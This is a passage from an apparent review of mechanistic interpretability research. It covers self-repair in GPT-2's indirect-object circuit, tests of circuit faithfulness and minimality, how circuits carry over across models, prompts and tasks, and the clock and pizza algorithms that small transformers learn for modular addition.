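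They measured self-repair by comparing two changes. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without counting its influence on later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect) = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

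Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. A small effect from ablating a head is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing, and researchers can't correct for self-repair by assuming it always restores a fixed share of the head's effect.

Some self-repair happens without a spare component. Before computing the logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by roughly its own size. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of self-repair.

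Another part of the backup behaviour comes from components that normally lower the answer's logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, connected the behaviour with heads that lower the logits of tokens that earlier components have made likely. Once the name movers are gone, these heads have less to suppress. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that, after they removed the name movers, the negative name movers lowered the logit difference less, and head 10.7 began to raise it. Rushing and Nanda found that some MLP neurons similarly erase part of what earlier components wrote, and that which neurons do this varies between prompts.

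The reason for self-repair remains unclear. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that each layer improves on a running prediction, so later layers correct errors whether they came from the model or from an experimenter's intervention.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues did not think it was enough for a circuit to match the model's score. They proposed three criteria. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in circuit C run normally, M the full model, and C∖K the circuit C with a further set of heads K knocked out. The criteria are then:

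```
Faithfulness:  |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness:  |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small
               for every set K of heads in C.

Minimality:    for every head v in C, some set K of other heads in C
               makes |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| large.
```

They illustrate these with a model that has two identical circuits, C1 and C2, joined by OR, so the model does the task if either one works. If we give a score of 1 for doing the task and 0 for failing, the results are:

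| Proposed circuit | What we knock out | Score of the proposed circuit | Score of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | nothing | 1 | 1 |
| C1 | C1 | 0 | 1 |
| C1 and C2 | C1 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 and C2 | C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 |

C1 alone is faithful but incomplete, because the model still works without it. C1 and C2 together are complete. They are also minimal, even though removing any single part changes nothing, because every part of C1 becomes essential once C2 is knocked out, and vice versa. Testing for completeness and minimality therefore requires knocking out several parts at once.

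The IOI circuit's logit difference is 0.46 away from the full model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues say it achieves 87% of the model's performance. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and only two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, was only 0.1 away, so it would be the better one if judged on faithfulness alone.

The larger circuit is preferred because it comes closer to being complete. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. When they knocked out random sets or whole classes, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the 13-head circuit fell much further behind it. They then searched for the worst case by adding heads to K one at a time to maximise the mismatch, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the other 87% is a coincidence).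 One of the sets they found contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The smaller circuit did about equally badly in this search, so neither is complete in the strict sense.

Every head passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, but the test is easy to pass. For each head, the researchers could choose which other heads to remove first (the set K), and even then some backup heads had an effect of only 0.04. A head also passes if removing it improves performance, because the formula uses the absolute difference. For example, with 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

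All these tests left the MLP blocks running, and the 26 heads can't do the task without them. With every MLP block after the first knocked out, the logit difference was −1.1. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLP blocks to later work.

### How much the 87% depends on the test

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit by its connections, but when they measured its faithfulness, they ablated whole heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with different choices:

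| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | higher |
| Use values from another sentence instead of a mean | lower |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the mean | higher |
| Put the repeated name first instead of second | higher |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | higher |

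The test that best fits the original claim ablates connections and takes account of the circuit's token positions. Its median score was well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

It matters when we average, because the percentage for a single prompt can be extreme. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average the differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, the circuit recovers 4/4.5, or 89%. If we first compute a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, an average of about 138%. Miller and colleagues found outliers of tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's difference is close to zero. Even without the outliers, the scores varied widely between prompts. The circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual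 sentences, since results that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. They tested this on the compiled model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. One connection in it carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. That connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, but not when the replacement values come from another input. An earlier comparison counted leaving it out as an error, even though the search methods used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods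 found the circuit perfectly.

They also warn that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit "and, therefore, a different underlying algorithm". A different circuit is plausible, but it wouldn't necessarily mean a different algorithm. A circuit with a few different heads or connections could still carry out the same three steps, as happens when the backup heads replace the name movers.

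### Statistical tests on six circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing how other circuits of the same size would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from compiled programs. The others were the IOI circuit, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small that compares years, and a circuit in a four-layer model that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

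Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the model on about half of the inputs and lower on the other half.
- Independence: after knocking out the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

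| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |

The IOI circuit failed all three tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, it came closest to passing the equivalence test, scoring higher than the full model on 24% of inputs. The main text lists the Python circuit as minimal, but the appendix lists it as failing the minimality test.

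The failure on minimality is consistent with the earlier result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads and Shi and colleagues tested connections. A head can be useful even if some of its connections are not. About 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit could be removed without making it less faithful. As more were removed, faithfulness sometimes fell and sometimes rose, which Shi and colleagues attribute to components such as the negative name movers.

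Passes on the equivalence and independence tests also deserve some caution, because a circuit passes if the data don't show a clear departure from the ideal, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues tested the induction circuit on only 40 sequences and did not study how often their tests miss a real departure.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and knocking it out did more damage than knocking out equally large random circuits. But when they replaced activations with values from a sentence with other names, knocking out the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero instead. They conclude that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit. The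 IOI circuit is far from a random selection of parts, but it isn't the only part of the model that matters for the task.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

All of these tests use a sample of inputs, so a circuit could pass them and still fail on an untested input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead try to prove that a circuit matches its model throughout a continuous region of inputs. They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and give it to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output. If the verifier shows that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, the circuit is faithful everywhere in the region. A second guarantee covers replacing the values of the parts outside the circuit with any values they could have for inputs in a given region.

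Hadad and colleagues also separate four meanings of "minimal", using a small network with inputs x1 and x2. It has six parts and combines them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

```
v1 = x2
v2 = v3 = x1
v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
v6 = 0
output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 XOR v4 XOR v5 XOR v6 = x2
```

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | all six parts |
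| Locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

The circuit of v1, v2 and v3 looks minimal if we remove one part at a time, but v2 and v3 cancel out, so we can remove them together. The last two circuits share no parts, yet both reproduce the output exactly. Proving that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal does not show that it is the only such circuit.

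A common search method goes through the parts once and removes each one the circuit doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues prove that the result is subset-minimal if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Their two guarantees together meet this condition in certain cases, but an ordinary faithfulness score may not. For IOI, the 13-head circuit was 0.1 away from the model, and the 26-head circuit that contains it was 0.46 away. With a tolerance of 0.2, adding the other 13 heads would make the faithful 13-head circuit unfaithful.

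Hadad and colleagues tested their method on small networks that classify images or process camera views from aircraft. Circuits found by sampling stayed faithful throughout the surrounding region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The proven circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger, but took 3 to 50 minutes each to find instead of less than a second. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models, and the experiments included no language models, so the IOI circuit still has no guarantee of this kind.

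## The indirect-object circuit in other models, prompts and tasks

Wang and colleagues studied one fully trained model and one kind of sentence. Researchers have since looked for their circuit in other models, earlier in training, and with other sentences and tasks. They may compare the heads themselves, the roles that heads play (such as name mover or S-inhibition head) or the algorithm. A role can move from one head to another without changing the algorithm, and the same heads can take part in different algorithms.

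### Heads that change roles during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens, using 154 saved checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model still did the task about as well, apparently because other heads took over its role.

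To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they worked out the finished model's circuit by path patching. They then went back to the saved copies, tested the heads again to see which played each role, and measured three shares:

| Effect on | Heads counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| the logits | name movers and copy-suppression heads | all heads |
| the name movers | S-inhibition heads | all heads that could affect them |
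| the S-inhibition heads | induction and duplicate-token heads | all heads that could affect them |

In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares stayed roughly level once the circuit had formed. The first was above 70% and the others were generally above 50%. If heads with some other role had taken over a step, that step's share would have fallen.

This is good evidence that the roles were stable, and somewhat weaker evidence that the algorithm was. The third share combines induction and duplicate-token heads, so it would not change if a model switched from one to the other. The larger models' circuits do have duplicate-token heads, while the 160-million-parameter model's circuit has none. Whether that counts as a different algorithm depends on whether "detect the repeated name" is a single step.

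Pythia also differs from GPT-2 small in the last step. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, but Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia's copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the wrong one. By that point both names are likely answers, and these heads push down the one that occurs more often. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with more heads sharing each role. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied only one family of models and only simple tasks, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

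### Comparing models by their activations

Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task using Congruity, their score for whether two models share an algorithm. The comparison doesn't require matching the models' heads. With ten variants of each model and activations from 200 sentences, the score averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. A score of 0.13 means that a variant of the same model was closer than a variant of the other model about 94% of the time.

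Sun and Toneva take this as agreement with earlier work on heads, in which GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. But GPT-2 medium is more like Pythia than like GPT-2 small in one important respect. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found all the roles from GPT-2 small in GPT-2 medium, except that the larger model's negative mover, head 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". This head affects the answer more than any other.

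The low score between families may therefore partly reflect other differences, such as training data or architecture, that affect activations without changing the algorithm. Sun and Toneva could not explain why the Pythia model with 160 million parameters scored higher than expected against GPT-2 medium, or why the one with 410 million did so against GPT-2 small.

### Models retrained to fill in masked text

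The models discussed so far are autoregressive, meaning they predict one token at a time from the text before it. A masked diffusion model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can make one by training an existing autoregressive model further. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two models made this way with their originals. Dream was made from Qwen2.5, and DiffuLLaMA was made from LLaMA-2. All four models have about 7 billion parameters.

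For each model and task, they took the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effects, using 500 prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly. They then calculated the average layer of the parts these edges connect, weighted by estimated effect. One of the other tasks was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Task and pair | Edges in both sets, of 1,000 | Average layer before and after |
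|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Qwen2.5 and Dream | about 320 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| Indirect object, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | about 160 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 and Dream | about 16 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | about 60 | 17.1, 5.3 |

(The paper reports edge overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number in either set, which was 0.193 and 0.088 for the indirect-object task.)

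Kong and colleagues conclude that when the preceding text is enough to answer, the converted models largely keep the old pathways or change only modestly in where the computation happens. The second description fits the indirect-object task better, because the computation stayed in the later layers but at least two-thirds of the strongest edges changed. They describe these sets of edges as summaries, not complete circuits, and they did not test whether the converted models still discard the repeated name. Their comparison therefore covers only which parts are used and where they are, and the algorithm could have stayed the same even with a large change in edges.

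### Sentences that the algorithm should get wrong

Changing the sentence can test the algorithm more directly. Suppose the text is "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". The right answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examines the GPT-2 small circuit on such variants, which repeat the indirect object.

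If a model answers such a sentence correctly, it can't be following the three steps as written, but it might still be using the same heads. The S-inhibition heads pass on information about the names they attend to. If they attended mostly to the second "John" and hardly at all to the second "Mary", that information could still make the name movers attend more to "Mary". In that case, the published list of heads would be right for these sentences even though the published algorithm was wrong.

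The indirect-object circuit can also fail systematically on benign inputs, which are not designed to break the algorithm, and on certain types of input. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this finding from a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which compared the circuit's behaviour with the full model's. The failures therefore show that the circuit is missing something the model uses, but not necessarily that the model uses a different algorithm.

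The average score can hide such failures, especially when the model makes a mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain model errors. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 640 of the paper's 60,000 prompts, so a circuit that always preferred the right name would agree with the model on 98.9% of them without explaining any of its errors.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

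Most methods average over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead trace a circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, explains why each head attends where it does. It splits up the head's attention score, where Ω is the matrix written W_QK for induction heads, and x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the positions the head attends from and to:

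```
score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = sum over k of σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)
```

The directions u_k and v_k and the weights σ_k come from a standard decomposition of Ω. Since x_d is itself a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a component and a direction. ACC++ then does the following:

1. Start with the heads that directly affect the answer.
2. For each one, estimate how much each term contributes to its attention.
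3. Remove the largest terms until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed terms are the "signals" that caused the head to attend there.
4. Do the same for x_s, then for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts that the models answered correctly and grouped the prompts whose circuits were similar. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on which name came first. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they formed many smaller groups, depending on the wording of the sentence. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had earlier found differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small. Its circuits were made of features, but they closely matched the known roles of the heads.

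Many signals were the same in both of GPT-2's groups, but those reaching the name mover 9.9 differed greatly between them. When the text began "Jack and Kelly" and the answer was "Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic procedure labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer was the first name, the signals had vaguer labels about repeated or parallel structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that the same head takes part in different mechanisms for finding the name.

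Some of this difference may have another explanation. In Wang and colleagues' account, the S-inhibition heads signal the earlier position of the repeated name, and this signal must change when the names swap positions. A single variable with two values would therefore also produce different inputs to head 9.9. Their swapping experiment supports this, since reversing that signal alone changed the model's answer. But a single position variable doesn't obviously explain the extra marking on "Kelly".

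The labels aren't strong enough evidence to decide between these readings. A language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the interpretability test. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal, so it leaves out part of the computation.

A similar mixture of shared heads and different signals appeared across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences grouped first by name order and then by language. The more two languages differed in syntax or ancestry, the more their circuits differed, with correlations of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. These figures are uncertain because four languages give only six pairs.

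### When one task gives several circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, question the assumption that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. They made variants of the indirect-object task by changing, for example, the number of people or the wording. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and tested it on the other variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise would explain.

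| Model | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Transfer in one direction could mean that one circuit contains the other, or that two different circuits partly overlap. Rai and colleagues treat the four pairs with no transfer as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. But the transfer test compares only which parts the model uses. If a model carried out the same steps with different heads on two variants, each circuit would lack heads that the other variant needs, and neither would transfer. Showing that the algorithm differs would also require testing what the heads do.

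Testing whether circuits work on each other's inputs is still more informative than counting the edges they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that had different edges but worked on each other's inputs, as "Many circuits for one behaviour" describes.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model has to remember which object is in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama 3.1 that covered both:

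| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both the addition and entity-binding circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had mostly joined two circuits, and the faithfulness scores did not show this. A search on a single task could also join separate circuits without anyone noticing.

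Rai and colleagues' alternative, data-driven circuit discovery, scores the importance of every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and then finds one circuit for each cluster. The resulting circuits differed in which prompts they were faithful to. The researchers sensibly treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms, because prompts could have different edge scores for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

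### Shared heads in the coloured-objects task

Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with one that looks unrelated. In the second task, the input might describe a table holding a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to output the pencil's colour. The input also includes one solved example. GPT-2 medium always output one of the three colours, but its answer was correct only 49.6% of the time.

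Path patching on the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks identified 32 important heads in total, of which 25 (78%) were in both circuits. The indirect-object circuit also had three inhibition heads and the negative mover, and the coloured-objects circuit also had three "content gatherer" heads.

| Step | Indirect object | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeat | "John" occurs again | "pencil" occurs again |
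| Use it to direct the mover heads | away from "John" | towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy a word | "Mary" | "blue" |

Merullo and colleagues tested the role of the content gatherer heads by blocking these heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three colours. Blocking it in three random heads instead left accuracy at about 50%.

The two tasks share an algorithm if it is described broadly as "use a repeat to decide what to copy", but they use the repeat in opposite ways. If the model followed the indirect-object rule in the colour task and discarded whatever went with the repeated word, it would discard "blue" and be left with two wrong colours. The same heads can detect repeats and copy words in both tasks, because the difference is in the signal between the two groups of heads. The tasks can therefore share 78% of their heads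 even though the step that determines the answer is reversed.

A head can also be so general that finding it in two circuits reveals little about either. Merullo and colleagues found 18 components in GPT-2 medium's circuit for completing a range of years, and three of them, all induction heads, also contribute to the indirect-object task. These heads match repeated tokens in both tasks, but the model then has to compare numbers in one and choose a name in the other. The 78% overlap figure also depends on the cutoff for counting a head as important, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

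The researchers found stronger evidence that part of the indirect-object circuit can work in the coloured-objects task. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours and gave the mover heads no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%.

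The researchers gave the model the answer by choosing which colours to suppress, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it could have found the answer this way on its own. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore has the same effect in both tasks, although the unaltered model doesn't use it effectively for coloured objects.

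### Combining circuits

If tasks share parts, researchers may be able to combine their circuits. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested this on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying, repeating or reversing them. They trained one transformer with about 58 million parameters on all ten, then found a circuit of individual neuron outputs for each.

Here too, the circuit for one task could often perform another task, but not the reverse. The circuit for repeating a string twice copied a string correctly 90% of the time, but the copying circuit never repeated one correctly, even though repeating is copying twice. This makes sense if the repeating circuit contains what copying needs, plus something that makes the model start again instead of stopping.

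Comparing outputs can also make circuits seem more alike than they are. The "echo" operation copies a string and then repeats its last symbol. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.74 on echo because the two operations' outputs share nearly all their symbols, but it never produced a fully correct answer.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits using set operations such as union, which keeps every neuron in either circuit. They report that some combinations could account for the model's behaviour on operations that the original circuits did not cover. This is better evidence of reusable parts than overlap alone, because the combined parts have to produce a new behaviour. It still doesn't identify the steps that the combined parts carry out. The model had also learned all ten operations together in training designed around combining them, which may have encouraged it to share parts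 more than an ordinary language model would.

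## Modular addition in small transformers

An algorithm's steps are easier to identify in modular addition than in the indirect-object task, because a one-layer transformer can learn modular addition and the intermediate quantities are short formulas. Researchers still disagree about how many algorithms these networks learn.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. One way to work this out is to turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and add the angles. Then 9 becomes 270°, 5 becomes 150°, and the sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock.

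Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a one-layer transformer had learned something similar for a clock with 113 hours. They gave the model two numbers and an equals sign, and trained it to output the sum modulo 113. If w is the angle that stands for one hour, the algorithm has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
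2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum.
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute a score, cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

Steps 2 and 3 use standard trigonometric identities:

```
cos(w(a+b))   = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b))   = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
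```

For 9 + 5 on the ordinary clock, step 1 gives (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. Step 2 gives (0.5, 0.87), the cosine and sine of 60°. In step 3, the correct answer, 2, scores 1; its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87; and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

On a clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. The model therefore does the same calculation at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. At frequency 14, each hour counts as 14/113 of a turn, so neighbouring numbers are about 45° apart. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2. Some wrong answers score higher, such as the number 16 further on, which scores about 2.6, but only the right answer gets the maximum score at every frequency.

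### The evidence for the Fourier solution

Nanda and colleagues call this algorithm Fourier multiplication, because a Fourier transform is the standard way to split a signal into waves. When they applied one to the weights between the MLP block and the logits, they found almost nothing except a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies. They then checked what the MLP block writes in each of these ten directions. In the cosine direction for frequency 14, it was close to

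```
44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)
```

This is nearly 44 times the first identity. Across the ten directions, the matching identity explained 93% to 98% of the variation.

Ablation supported the same account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP block's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 numbers the same probability.

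These tests establish the products of sines and cosines by the time the MLP block has finished, but they say less about which part does the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues attribute it to the attention heads and the MLP block together. The later dispute is mostly about this step. (Pretrained language models also seem to add numbers in a partly clock-like way, as "Comparing years and adding numbers in language models" describes.)

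Knowing the frequencies also let them watch the circuit form. The model soon memorised the 30% of possible pairs it was trained on, but it began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The five-frequency circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the model's answers to new pairs were still poor. They improved suddenly when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

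*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an extreme version of this in networks that have only an MLP. Their input weights are close to square waves, and the shift of each neuron's output wave equals the sum of the shifts of its two input waves. This relationship largely held even when so many training labels were wrong that the network couldn't generalise. An idealised network built from the shifts in such models scored 95.8%, while the models themselves scored 0.40%. Part of that improvement may come from the reconstruction, which uses clean waves.

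The frequencies a network learns seem to depend partly on chance. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), several frequencies compete within each neuron early in training, and their random starting sizes and phases determine which one dominates. Two networks can therefore follow the same three steps using entirely different frequencies.

### Averaging the two points

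Ordinary attention can multiply because both its weights and the information it copies depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers whose attention always gives every position the same weight, so it can only add the two numbers' vectors together. These models still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues looked for an algorithm that doesn't need attention to multiply. They call the Fourier solution the "clock" and their alternative the "pizza".

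The pizza algorithm starts from the same points on a circle but takes the point halfway between them. For 9 + 5, the midpoint of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25). Its direction from the centre is 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling this gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. Any pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 30° and 210°, and both angles double to 60°. The algorithm is named after pizza because the answer depends on which pair of opposite slices the midpoint lies in.

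A network can approximately double an angle using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the midpoint is (x, y) and m is its distance from the centre, then:

```
|x| − |y|                  ≈ m·cos(w(a+b))
(|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2   ≈ m·sin(w(a+b))
```

For 9 + 5, these come to 0.18 and 0.35, which gives a direction of about 63°, and the nearest hour is still 2. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this calculation in real networks.

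The two algorithms give different scores. The clock's score for c is cos(w(a+b−c)), and the pizza's is the same thing multiplied by m, which equals |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The pizza therefore gets less certain as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, and it fails completely when they are opposite each other:

| Sum | Right answer | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
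| 1 + 1 | 2 | 30° | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 2 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 9 + 3 | 12 | none | 0 |
| 11 + 5 | 4 | none | 0 |

The last three sums have the same midpoint, the centre of the clock, so their answers can't be distinguished using the midpoint alone. On a clock with 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some midpoints are so close to the centre that small errors change the answer.

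Using several frequencies mostly solves this, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network's embeddings, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got 100%.

The pizza network also had three extra circles, each compensating for a weakness in one of the main circles. They use angles twice as large, which puts opposite numbers in the same place. On the ordinary clock, 9 and 3 would both move to 180°. The opposite point is 0°, or 12 o'clock, which is the right answer for 9 + 3. Similarly, 11 and 5 both move to 300°, and the opposite point is 120°, or 4 o'clock. In the finished network, these extra circles contributed little, and alone they reached only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues guess that they mattered more earlier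 in training.

### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart without tracing each network by hand.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, where 1 means the gradients point the same way. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect on the logit. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other.

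Distance irrelevance is about the logit of the right answer. In the pizza, this logit depends on the difference a − b, but in the clock it shouldn't. The measure is

(average spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference) ÷ (spread among all pairs)

A low value means that the difference between the numbers accounts for most of the variation, as it does in the pizza.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
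|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

To see how networks move from one algorithm to the other, they added a setting α, the attention rate:

new attention = α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (the same weight everywhere)

Attention is constant at α = 0 and ordinary at α = 1. As α rose, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at a higher α, and Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Some networks in between may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

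All these networks answered every sum correctly, so measuring their accuracy would not have revealed the change. The comparison leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms in detail.

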